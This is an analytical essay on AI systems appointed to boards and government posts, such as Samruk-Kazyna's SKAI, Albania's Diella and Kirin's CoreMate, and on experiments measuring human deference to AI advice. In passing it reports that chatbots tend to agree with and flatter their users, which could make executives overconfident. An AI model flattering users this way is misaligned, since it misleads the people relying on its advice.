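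Whether directors defer to an AI system may depend on the question. They may accept its revenue forecast without much thought but ignore its advice on whether to dismiss the chief executive.

Judges are a useful comparison for ministers and directors because they have power and must usually give reasons for their decisions. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on AI in courts and concludes that AI has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This counts against the idea that officials routinely defer to an AI's score. But the average effect could be modest even if some judges nearly always follow the score and others ignore it, and Dyevre finds large gaps in what researchers know about such differences.

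Deference also depends on whether other people can see it. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers accepted about 14% fewer AI recommendations when someone evaluating them could see how much they relied on the AI. Detailed minutes might have the same effect on directors who fear looking lazy. At Samruk-Kazyna, minutes might have the opposite effect, because a director who keeps rejecting advice from the government's appointee could look obstructive.

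### Simulated boards

The best-known comparison of human and AI boards comes from Stanislav Shekshnia of INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of the Wharton School. *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) describes how six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots discussed the same business case. Human experts and AI assessors then rated the boards on eight criteria, including decision quality, use of facts and the chair's performance.

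The AI board did better on almost everything. The assessors complained that the human directors circled around the options and made little use of the board papers, while the chatbots cited figures and agreed on next steps. The chatbots were weaker on the informal and personal side of a meeting. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, INSEAD's summary of the research, concludes that such boards can already help companies test plans but will not replace directors.

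The experiment shows that chatbots can hold an orderly discussion of a written case. It is weaker evidence that they make better decisions, because nobody carried out the decisions to see which worked. Clear, well-organised speech also scores well under several of the headings, and language models produce it easily. A 2024 simulation by the Cambridge Judge Business School had a more objective measure of success. Its 344 participants ran an imaginary car company, and the AI beat them on profit and market share but coped badly with unexpected events.

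Neither simulation measures deference, because no human director had to decide whether to follow an AI colleague. Their results may still increase deference, since a director who hears that AI boards outperform human ones has a reason to trust the system.

Participants in a simulation also have no liability. Real directors who could be sued might check a recommendation more carefully, or might follow it because a documented recommendation is easy to defend. Another reason for caution, according to the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm BCG, is that executives outside the laboratory face shifting problems and often have poor data.

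### Executives who consulted ChatGPT

An experiment reported in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi 2025) comes closer to measuring deference. More than 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the question in small groups without AI, and the rest to consult ChatGPT without talking to one another. Everyone then submitted a second forecast.

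| | After talking to peers | After consulting ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the forecast | down $2.20 | up $5.11 |
| Accuracy compared with the first forecast | better | worse |
| Forecasts given to a decimal place | less common | more common |

The researchers treated the decimals as a sign of overconfidence. They suggest that ChatGPT extrapolated from the past rise in the share price, and that its detailed answers impressed people. In a group, by contrast, nobody wanted to look naive by naming an extreme figure.

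The executives clearly changed their forecasts after consulting ChatGPT, but accuracy was tested on only one share over one month. If Nvidia's price had jumped, the same changes would have looked wise. The version of ChatGPT they used also had no live market data, which a current system could look up.

The experiment also didn't test the arrangement that matters most for a board, in which people consult an AI and then debate its answer as a team. Çelebi relays a recommendation to do this, which is sensible. The executives who used ChatGPT didn't talk with their colleagues, so the difference between the groups might be due as much to the missing conversation as to the chatbot's advice.

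### Groups with an AI participant

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) put an AI into group conversations. They asked 138 online groups of three people to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Each person saw six facts about every candidate, four shared with the whole group and two private. Each person's facts favoured a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew.

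A third of the groups had no AI help. In another third, an AI sent private messages to each member, and in the rest it wrote to the whole group. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It had no access to the facts about the candidates and was not told which one was best.

Only 15 of the 46 groups without help unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 26 of 46 in each of the other two conditions. Groups in which the AI wrote to everyone also revealed more private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 instead of 1.7.

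These groups improved without deferring to the AI, because it had no informed judgement to offer. That is encouraging for boards, where one director often knows something the others don't. But the groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, and an AI that makes agreement easier could do harm if it also favoured one of the options. The participants were strangers who would earn a bonus if they all chose the best candidate, whereas directors may have old loyalties and careers at stake.

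A real company has reportedly tried something similar. *The AI director that never cast a vote* (2026), published by New Zealand's Institute of Directors, describes a European family firm that is nearly 200 years old. The firm was considering a €140 million plan to automate two plants and reviewing its €600 million of reserves. For six months an AI system processed the board's records without commenting. It then attended every meeting, without a vote, and showed the directors how long each had spoken, how often they challenged one another and how quickly they agreed.

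Within four meetings, the two most talkative directors' share of speaking time fell from almost two-thirds to well under half. The board took about twice as long to agree on contested matters and sent two proposals back for more evidence. The directors also rejected some of the system's assumptions. Its analysis assumed the reserves could be used more efficiently, but the board kept them so that the family could refuse a takeover or outside investors. One director noticed that the automation analysis had left out the plant's importance to its town, and the board changed the plan.

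In Brandon Hutcheson's account, an AI with a seat on the board made the directors less deferential, at least to one another. However, Hutcheson works in the technology industry, did not identify the company and had no similar board to compare it with. He also said that the gap between the doubts directors wrote down privately and those they voiced had almost disappeared. Directors may have become more willing to speak up, but the system had access to their private notes, so they may instead have stopped writing their doubts down.

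Adding more AI members would not necessarily increase their influence proportionally. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) finds that mixed groups do not change steadily as the share of AI agents rises. Whether the systems agree may matter more. In the income task, participants with three AI advisers switched to the majority's answer 84% of the time when all three disagreed with them, but 44% when the three were divided. With five advisers in the reoffending task, one dissenting AI reduced switching from 67% to 38%.

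A board with a single AI member does not get this kind of warning. It could put the same question to another company's AI system and show the directors any difference before they vote. But both systems might make the same mistake, and their agreement would then make the directors too confident.

### Whether a name, a face or a title matters

Diella has an actor's face, and Aiden Insight has a human name. Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether such features make people rely more on AI. They gave 88 new participants panels of three AIs with photographs, names and a conversational tone, and compared these participants with people from the first part of the study who had seen plain panels. The table shows how often participants who had disagreed with the AI majority switched to its answer.

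| Task | Plain AIs | AIs with faces and names |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 64% | 63% |
| Reoffending | 40% | 41% |
| Dating | 45% | 52% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although a separate check confirmed that people found the second set of AIs more human. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups took part at different times. With about 30 people per task in each group, it could also easily miss a small effect. Still, it does not support the idea that a face makes people obey. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that a more authoritative role might have a stronger effect, but they did not test one.

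*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the effect of giving an AI a title. The researchers gave managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to find errors in five documents, which were the same for everyone in a given field. Some managers were told that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool, others that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had written them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had. The results cover 813 managers.

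On average, the label made no significant difference, but managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts reacted strongly to it. The table shows the results for the AI tool and how they changed when the same drafts came from ALEX-3. The figures are from a preliminary version of the study.

| | Company has no AI on its chart: tool | Change with ALEX-3 | Company has AI on its chart: tool | Change with ALEX-3 |
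|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors (out of 100) | 49 | +1.5 | 44 | −6.9 |
| Managers who asked for another review | 45% | −3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility managers gave themselves | 62% | +0.5 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility they gave the AI | 12% | +2 points | 19% | +8 points |

Requesting another review cost managers money if they had already caught most of the errors. Managers in the last column therefore checked less well and were more willing to pass the work on. The human employee's name did not have these effects, so the word "employee" alone cannot explain them. A board has less opportunity to pass work on, because it is supposed to be the last check.

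Normalization would predict this pattern, in which an AI's title has no effect on people who find it strange but makes people less careful once their organisation has accepted it. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that one manager told the researchers about an AI agent called Kevin. When something went wrong, people at the company asked, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

But the result comes from a small subgroup. About 23% of the managers in the initial survey worked at companies with AI on the org chart. If the share was similar in the experiment, the subgroup had roughly 60 people for each label. Such companies also tend to be large and to work in technology or finance, although Wiles and colleagues found that neither size nor industry produced the same pattern.

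The descriptions also differed in more than the title. ALEX-3 had a name, had been on the team for six months and reported to the manager, while the manager had only recently started using the tool. Any of these details could have affected how much people trusted the drafts. An AI employee is also a subordinate, whereas SKAI is formally the other directors' equal.

Later accounts overgeneralize the finding. A summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, says that managers found 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, but omits that there was no effect on the average manager. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* likewise says that managers check an AI's work less carefully once they think of it as a coworker.

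*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI manager could pay workers 40% less without reducing their motivation or sense of fairness. The 382 workers studied also reacted less emotionally to an AI's evaluation than to a person's. People may therefore protest less about an AI's decision, but these workers could not overrule their manager, whereas directors can overrule SKAI.

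### Surveys of directors and executives

Surveys show what people say they would do, and some of the most quoted figures come from companies with something to sell.

Between June and September 2024, researchers interviewed more than 50 chairs, vice chairs and committee heads at large companies, including Nestlé and Shell. Very few had made AI part of their board work, according to INSEAD Knowledge, and those who had were using ordinary chatbots. A Swiss chair ran his board papers through ChatGPT to produce questions for the meeting. An Austrian chair asked a model to simulate scenarios for an acquisition, which helped the board decide the deal was too risky.

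In the Austrian case, an AI's advice affected a decision even though the AI had no seat or title. A Finnish chair used ChatGPT to review a two-day strategy retreat, and the directors became more confident when ChatGPT's recommendations matched their own. But chatbots tend to agree with their users, so the match may have been weak evidence that the strategy was good.

AI use has grown quickly since then. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026) cites a large international survey by Yotzov and others, in which AI adoption by top executives rose by more than 50% in 2025. Chief executives used it more than their colleagues. These executives are managers rather than independent directors, and the figure covers all their work. INSEAD Knowledge's *Adult Supervision* reports from a survey that many directors have tried to learn about generative AI, though this falls well short of using it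 to read board papers.

In a poll of 500 chief executives, 94% thought AI could give better advice than at least one of their board members. INSEAD's summary cites the poll without saying who paid for it. A chief executive only had to think poorly of one director to agree, and may resent being supervised by the board. SAP, which sells business software, found that about 74% of executives had more confidence in AI's business advice than in advice from colleagues or friends, according to Bana and Julka.

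Wiles and colleagues came closer to asking whether people would accept an AI as a fellow director. Among managers who had worked with the "AI tool" label, 57% would have been comfortable managing an AI employee, but only 33% were comfortable with having an AI agent on their company's organisation chart. People seem to accept AI more readily as a subordinate than as an official member of the organisation. Employees of BCG, which advises companies on AI, co-wrote the study, though the finding is hardly favourable to AI.

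People can think well of an adviser without changing their behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a donation with a chatbot, with another person or not at all. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic. The amounts given did not differ between the three groups. An executive who tells SAP that AI gives better advice might likewise do what he had already planned.

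### The missing experiment

On present evidence, deference depends more on the AI's advice than on its formal position. People respond to how confident the system is, whether several systems agree, and what kind of question it is answering. Whether the AI gives reasons also seems to matter. In interviews for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people who had faced moral choices described the AI as a guide if it had given reasons, and stressed its lack of authority if it had not. Giving the AI a name or a face made no clear difference, and giving it a title mattered in only one subgroup.

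A seat could still increase deference through the rules that come with it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) points out that an organisation's rules can give authority to a machine's output even if the machine itself lacks the kind of authority a person can hold. The corroboration rule at VITAL's fund did this, and so would a duty to record reasons for rejecting SKAI's advice but not a consultant's.

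No published experiment appears to have varied a board seat or public office while keeping the advice the same. Research on human groups that include a language model is generally thin, as *Who Does What?* (2026) notes. The experiment would be fairly simple to design:

1. Researchers recruit experienced directors, put them on boards of six, and give every board the same papers on a past business decision whose outcome is known but disguised.
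2. Each director votes privately before seeing any advice.
3. Every board receives the same AI recommendation, word for word. A third of the boards receive it as an unsigned annex to the papers, a third from a named observer, and a third from a member with a vote.
4. Half of the boards in each group receive sound advice and the other half receive advice with a serious error in it.
5. The directors discuss the case and vote again, and the researchers count how many moved towards the AI's answer.

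The researchers should compare only the human votes, because an AI member's own vote changes the result even if it persuades nobody. They should also look separately at the boards that received bad advice. If giving the AI a seat makes directors follow good and bad advice equally often, it adds to automation bias. If they follow only the good advice more often, it makes them pay more attention. The researchers could also require another set of boards to record their reasons for disagreeing with the AI, which would separate the effect of the AI's title from the effect of that rule.

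Finding enough directors is difficult. Suppose that 40% would follow bad advice from an annex and 50% would follow it from a voting member. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the researchers would need about 385 directors per group if all of them decided independently. But directors who have just talked to one another influence each other's votes, and even a modest correlation of 0.2 between the votes on each board would double the number to 770 per group, or nearly 130 boards. These figures cover only the boards given bad advice.

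A cheaper version would have directors read the papers and vote alone, but it would leave out the conversation. Samruk-Kazyna could also run a trial on its own board. For a random half of the agenda items, directors could receive SKAI's analysis under its name and with its vote, and for the rest they could receive it as an unsigned note from the fund's staff. The directors would have more at stake than in a laboratory, although they might soon recognise SKAI's style in the unsigned notes.

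## Whether such appointments spread, last and gain powers

AI appointments have become more frequent since 2024, but none of the twelve in the table has gained a stronger formal right than its sponsor first announced. The table covers systems with both a name and a title or seat, so it leaves out Salesforce's Einstein, which had no title, and the unnamed system that attended a European family firm's board meetings.

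| Year | Body | System | Formal right | Documented working role | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Deep Knowledge Ventures | VITAL | Announced as an equal vote, later observer | Screening investments, by the fund's account | Out of use by September 2019 |
| 2016 | Tieto | Alicia T | Vote in one unit's leadership team | None published | Unclear |
| 2022 | NetDragon's main subsidiary | Tang Yu | Title of rotating chief executive | Office tasks, by the company's account | Unclear |
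| 2022 | Dictador | Mika | Title of chief executive | Interviews and appearances | Unclear since 2023 |
| 2023 | Romania's government | ION | Honorary adviser | Collecting public comments | Website dead by early 2025 |
| 2024 | IHC | Aiden Insight | Board observer | Analysing accounts | In place, with more functions, at IHC's last report |
| 2024 | Real Estate Institute of New South Wales | Alice Ing | Board adviser | Supplying information to the board | In use in October 2025 |
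| 2025 | Kirin | CoreMate | Title of "AI executive" | Raising points at executive meetings | Extended to subsidiaries in April 2026 |
| 2025 | Albania's government | Diella | Title of minister | Public-services assistant, speeches | In place, with no recorded part in awards |
| 2025 | Samruk-Kazyna | SKAI | Board seat with a vote | Reporting on purchasing | On the board as a pilot |
| 2026 | UAE Cabinet and federal boards | National AI System | Advisory member | None published | In place, according to official statements |
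| 2026 | UAE Cabinet | Cabinet AI Adviser | Adviser | Policy analysis, as announced | Approved in September 2026 |

Seven systems still held their positions when their sponsors last mentioned them. VITAL and ION no longer hold theirs, and the status of three others is unclear. Only VITAL's formal rights changed, from an announced vote to observer status. Aiden Insight and CoreMate took on more work without gaining a vote.

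All seven surviving systems date from 2024 or later. Sponsors may have become more committed, or these systems may be too new to have disappeared. Twelve cases are also too few to rule out much. Even if each appointment had a one in five chance of eventually gaining a stronger right, there would be a 7% chance that none of the twelve had.

The table probably misses some appointments too. Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, told Birchall (2026, *Bots in the boardroom*) that he knew of boards that had given a bot a seat and a vote, though he called this "very uncommon". A company that does this quietly may have more serious plans for the system than one that announces it.

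Journalists sometimes report a plan as if a government had already carried it out. According to Public Finance's *Machinery of government*, Albania had been gradually transferring procurement responsibilities to Diella since September 2025. In fact, nobody had yet built the software for this. Journalists write much less about the end of such appointments, as happened with ION.

### Romania's honorary adviser

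In March 2023 Romania's prime minister, Nicolae Ciucă, presented ION, an AI system, in Bucharest as an honorary adviser to his government (Khatsenkova, 2023, *Romania's prime minister has hired the world's first AI government adviser*). ION took the form of a mirror that could hold a conversation. Its software gathered comments from social media and a website, then sorted them by topic and mood to show officials what worried the public. According to RFE/RL, ION's script included the promise "I will be present at government meetings on your behalf".

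The advertising agency McCann Romania developed ION with Humans.ai, a Romanian AI and blockchain company. *How Did an AI Get an Official Job in the Romanian Government?* (2023), published by the trade site LBB, says ION's first public appearance generated more than €3 million of "earned media", or coverage that a client doesn't pay for.

In ION's first month, the research ministry counted 750,000 messages and social media tags and more than 2.5 million website visits, according to Mirea (2023), in *AI gov't adviser ION receives 750k messages, over 2.5 million visits*. These figures show clear public curiosity about ION, but not whether any minister acted on a message. Humans.ai claims in *The Blockchain of AIs* that ION's briefings shaped national policy, but doesn't name a policy. An illustration on the same page shows ION connected to 47 ministries, more than twice as many as Romania had.

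Ciucă left office in June 2023, little more than three months after the launch. ION's website had stopped responding by early 2025, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *Project Ion* (2025) lists the project as "stagnant or on pause". But OECD's *ION* (2025), an entry that Romania's national contact point added to a database of AI policies in September 2025, gives its status as "Active". A count of government AI advisers based on that database would therefore have included one whose website had been down for months. Humans.ai still uses ION to advertise its services, and lists later projects in Oman and the Indian state of Maharashtra.

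ION may have faded because the politician who appointed it left. The same could happen to SKAI, since Nurlan Zhakupov, who introduced it, no longer runs Samruk-Kazyna. If the fund's new management keeps SKAI and uses it more, that will be better evidence of its value than Zhakupov's statements.

### An AI adviser for a whole government

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reports that on 20 June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. The system would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the board of every federal entity and government company. The plan followed trials with the Cabinet that Middle East AI News called successful.

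This plan has a single row in the table but covers more than one body, unlike most of the other appointments. It would also put the same adviser on a company's board and in the Cabinet that oversees the company. If the system made a mistake, the board and the Cabinet might both accept it, and each might take the other's agreement as confirmation.

It is unclear how much of this happened in January. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes the system in the present tense as an advisory member of all these boards, and Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* dates its deployment on federal boards to January 2026. But the government does not appear to have published any advice the system gave. In January, the Cabinet's secretary-general said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that "responsibility and authority must always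 remain firmly human", according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026).

On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved the "Cabinet AI Adviser System", a set of 32 specialised assistants. They will analyse policies and laws, estimate their effects, compare them with practice abroad and make recommendations, according to Al Amir (2026), in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*. Both Al Amir and Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* ("Emirati experts", 2026) describe the system as new, which is odd if the Cabinet had already had an AI adviser for eight months. The September system may be the earlier one renamed, its replacement, or the first one ministers could use, so the table may count one adviser twice.

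The new system will also check whether officials carry out ministers' decisions. In Al Bayan's report, Emirati specialists say it will not replace people in making decisions, but one of them, Mohammed Al Ketbi, expects government AI to go beyond advice and help carry decisions out. It could divide a goal into tasks, watch for delays and identify when more action may be needed. If officials always acted on its alerts, the system would have a good deal of power in practice, even without a vote.

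This sequence is the best support so far for the normalization view. The government announced an advisory seat for an AI system, then approved one with a wider role. In April 2026 it also changed the name of one of the bodies due to receive the adviser, from the Ministerial Development Council to the AI and Development Council. Dubai Media Office reports that the council will supervise the expansion of AI across federal operations.

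In April 2025, however, two months before it announced the advisory seat, the UAE had already approved an AI system meant to speed up law-making by as much as 70%. The seat could be a product of that policy rather than a cause of what followed. Albania also planned to automate procurement before it gave Diella a title.

### Alice Ing and CoreMate

The Real Estate Institute of New South Wales (REINSW) appointed a chatbot called Alice Ing as an adviser to its board on 30 May 2024. REINSW is an Australian trade body representing more than 2,000 agencies, and the chatbot runs within ChatGPT. REINSW (2024) claimed that Alice had an IQ of 155 and was the world's smartest board adviser. An IQ score compares a person with other people of the same age, so it means little for a chatbot.

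The work promised for Alice, the AI board adviser at the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales (REINSW), was modest: finding the institute's documents, summarising them during meetings and pointing out conflicts with its code of ethics. The institute already had a chatbot called Bruce on its members' helpline and another called SIM for training, so Alice extended its use of AI to the boardroom and added a title. A REINSW page lists Alice as board adviser for the 2023–2024 term. In October 2025 the institute's chief executive wrote in *AI in real estate* that the benefits of the appointment were "becoming broader every day" (McKibbin, 2025). This is general praise, like IHC's for Aiden Insight.

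Kirin, a Japanese drinks and pharmaceuticals group, brought CoreMate, an "AI executive", into its Group Executive Committee in July 2025. Kirin Holdings' *Introducing an AI executive based on the KIRIN Digital Vision 2035* (2025) explains that CoreMate consists of 12 AI personalities built from ten years of board and committee records, other internal papers and outside information. The personalities discuss an agenda item, and the points they raise appear on a screen for the managers in the meeting room. Employees can also test a proposal on CoreMate before submitting it. Kirin expected to use the system in more than 30 committee meetings a year.

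In May 2026 Kirin Holdings compared meetings from August 2025 to March 2026 with those in the same months a year earlier. According to its *AI Executive "CoreMate" Rolled Out to Group Operating Companies* (2026), the later meetings were shorter, the share of remarks that added or changed a perspective was about 1.2 times as high, and the share of discussion with a medium- or long-term view was about 1.4 times as high.

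Kirin is the only sponsor in the table to have published such a comparison, and using the same months avoids seasonal differences. But Kirin gave no starting percentages, so a rise to 1.2 times the earlier figure could mean from 10% to 12% or from 50% to 60%. It also did not say who classified the remarks or whether CoreMate's contributions counted. A different agenda could have produced the same changes, and a more varied discussion does not always lead to a better decision.

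CoreMate has since spread to the executive committees of Kirin's subsidiaries, including its brewery and soft drinks companies. Kirin expects this to bring the group's priorities into each subsidiary's meetings. That may be useful, but it also gives head office influence in meetings its managers do not attend. In September 2025 Kirin also planned to use CoreMate on its board of directors, but its May 2026 announcement about the subsidiaries did not mention the board.

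Kirin next plans "virtual meetings", in which the AI personalities debate an item and show managers the resulting options. The managers will still decide, but they may spend less time on options that the AI discussion left out. This resembles Niu's argument that power moves to whoever selects what a ruler sees. This shift in power could happen just as easily if CoreMate were called a planning tool.

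### Whether sponsors copy one another

The formal rights given to AI systems have not trended upward. Sponsors announced votes in 2014, 2016 and 2025, and advisory or observer positions in 2023, 2024 and 2026. None of the advisers or observers has gained a vote. If institutions had copied earlier appointments and built on them, these rights should have grown over time.

There is some direct evidence that organisations copy each other's appointments. When the Real Estate Institute appointed Alice Ing, its chief executive cited an international precedent "particularly among leading global IT companies" but did not name the companies. Tieto would fit the description, but it announced that Alicia T would have a vote, whereas Alice Ing can only advise.

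Japan offers a clearer example of companies copying the idea of an AI boss, though they did not give it a formal office. Asia Business Daily's *Expansion of 'AI CEO' and 'AI Boss' in Japan* describes several companies adopting such systems in 2025, including the banking group SMBC. In SMFG's *Inside SMBC's AI CEO and Beyond*, Tomoya Hasebe, the group's chief of staff, said that its "AI CEO" was not a world first and that his team had interviewed several companies with similar projects. The AI CEO is a chatbot modelled on the real chief executive, and employees ask it about daily tasks and careers.

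Sponsors may copy one another more often than they admit, because naming a predecessor would undermine their claim to be first. Romania advertised the first AI government adviser and Albania the first AI minister. Alice Ing was billed as an "Australian first", and Samruk-Kazyna called SKAI the first in its region.

The prediction about new laws has not come true either, though four years remain before the end of 2030. No country is known to have changed its law to let an AI system count as a member of a board or cabinet. In Kazakhstan, Birchall reports, the financial regulator says that SKAI's appointment breaches national law. The fund's chief executive at the time said SKAI had "voted on all the items" at its first meeting. SKAI remains on the board despite the regulator's objection, and the government has not legalised its position.

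### What the public would accept

Most of the polling on AI in public office comes from Spain's IE University, which has surveyed attitudes to technology since 2019. Its questions have changed so much that the answers can't be read as a trend.

| Date | Sample | Question, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 2,500 adults in seven European countries | Whether AI should make policy decisions instead of politicians | About 25% in favour |
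| 2021 | 2,769 people in 11 countries | Whether algorithms should replace some members of parliament | Over 50% of Europeans in favour |
| October 2025 | 3,010 adults in ten European countries | Whether they would prefer a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes or a flawless AI boss | 90.3% chose the human |

The 2019 figures come from World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). Someone may accept an algorithm in a few parliamentary seats and still want politicians to make policy, so the 2019 and 2021 results don't establish that support doubled in two years. In describing the 2021 result, IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* suggests a more drastic change than Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021), which specifies "some" members. Some countries also differed greatly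 from the European average: 69% of people in the UK opposed the idea, as did 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany.

In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025*, at least 84% of respondents in every country surveyed preferred a human boss to an AI one, even though the question assumed that the AI would make no mistakes. In the same poll, 81.2% would not let an AI manage their savings and investments, which suggests that many may also object to one helping to run a sovereign wealth fund. Opposition to an AI minister may be weaker, because people would have to deal with an AI boss every day, while a minister is a distant figure whom they may already distrust.

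Election results suggest less support for AI politicians than the 2021 survey did. Kayser-Bril notes that Victor Miller, who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 as an AI candidate, won 327 of about 11,500 votes, or just under 3%. Miller was a little-known outsider, so many voters may have rejected him rather than the AI. Still, agreeing with a pollster about replacing politicians has no consequences, and much of that agreement may reflect dissatisfaction with politicians.

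No published survey appears to have measured opinion before and after Diella's appointment. The 2025 poll took place a month later, but it did not cover Albania, and none of its 23 questions were about AI in public office. IE University could repeat its 2021 question in the same countries. Any change could have many causes besides Diella, but steady or falling support would be evidence against the idea that an AI minister has made people more willing to accept AI in government.

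### Titles compared with ordinary AI use

The table lists five appointments from the ten years up to 2023 and seven from the next three years, so the rate has risen from one every two years to more than two a year. Ordinary use of AI is far more common, with US federal agencies reporting more than 1,700 uses. The UAE wants half of its government's operations to use software that can carry out tasks by itself within two years. In May 2026 the UAE Cabinet approved the first group of public services to adopt such software, according to Dubai Media Office.

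Other UAE bodies use AI without making it a member. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reports that in September AI tools shaped the Abu Dhabi Executive Council's discussion of public programmes. Two months later the federal government announced the FedAI platform, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

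In April 2026 Lloyds became the first company in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Birchall also cites a survey of more than 400 directors and senior executives in which 49% of directors said their boards were reviewing which decisions people should continue to make, though these reviews may not lead to any changes. The survey came from Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards.

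Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, which administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that AI mostly summarises papers and tidies up minutes, but that some boards have reportedly used it to break a stalemate. SKAI's vote is not known to have broken one. Boards may therefore already have settled more disagreements using AI with no formal title than using all the systems in the table.

Delegation is growing quickly in institutions that never gave an AI system a title, which counts against the normalization view. Its supporters could reply that well-known cases such as Diella make AI seem more acceptable everywhere, but the federal agencies' use of AI was already doubling before Diella became a minister.

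The comparison also weakens the argument that AI needs a seat to improve decisions. Boards that find AI useful could give it a seat, at least as an observer, yet very few have. One chief executive told Brian Stafford, who runs the board software company Diligent, that he would immediately replace some of his directors with AI. He said he wanted to make them nervous, but that is a poor reason for a company to weaken the people who supervise its chief executive.

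The publicity view more easily explains the gap between titles and use. The first company to appoint an AI adviser attracts far more attention than the hundredth would. If publicity is the motive, sponsors would keep inventing new titles and lose interest once the coverage stops. ION fits this pattern well, but Kirin does not, because it extended CoreMate to more meetings nine months after introducing it.

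The pace of appointments provides less evidence about shielding, because an official can also blame a bad decision on software that has no title. None of the twelve sponsors is known to have blamed its system for one. Kayser-Bril expected Diella to outlast most other political avatars because software that nobody can audit could help officials hide a rigged tender. Diella has lasted more than a year, but its survival can't support his explanation until Diella helps choose who wins contracts.
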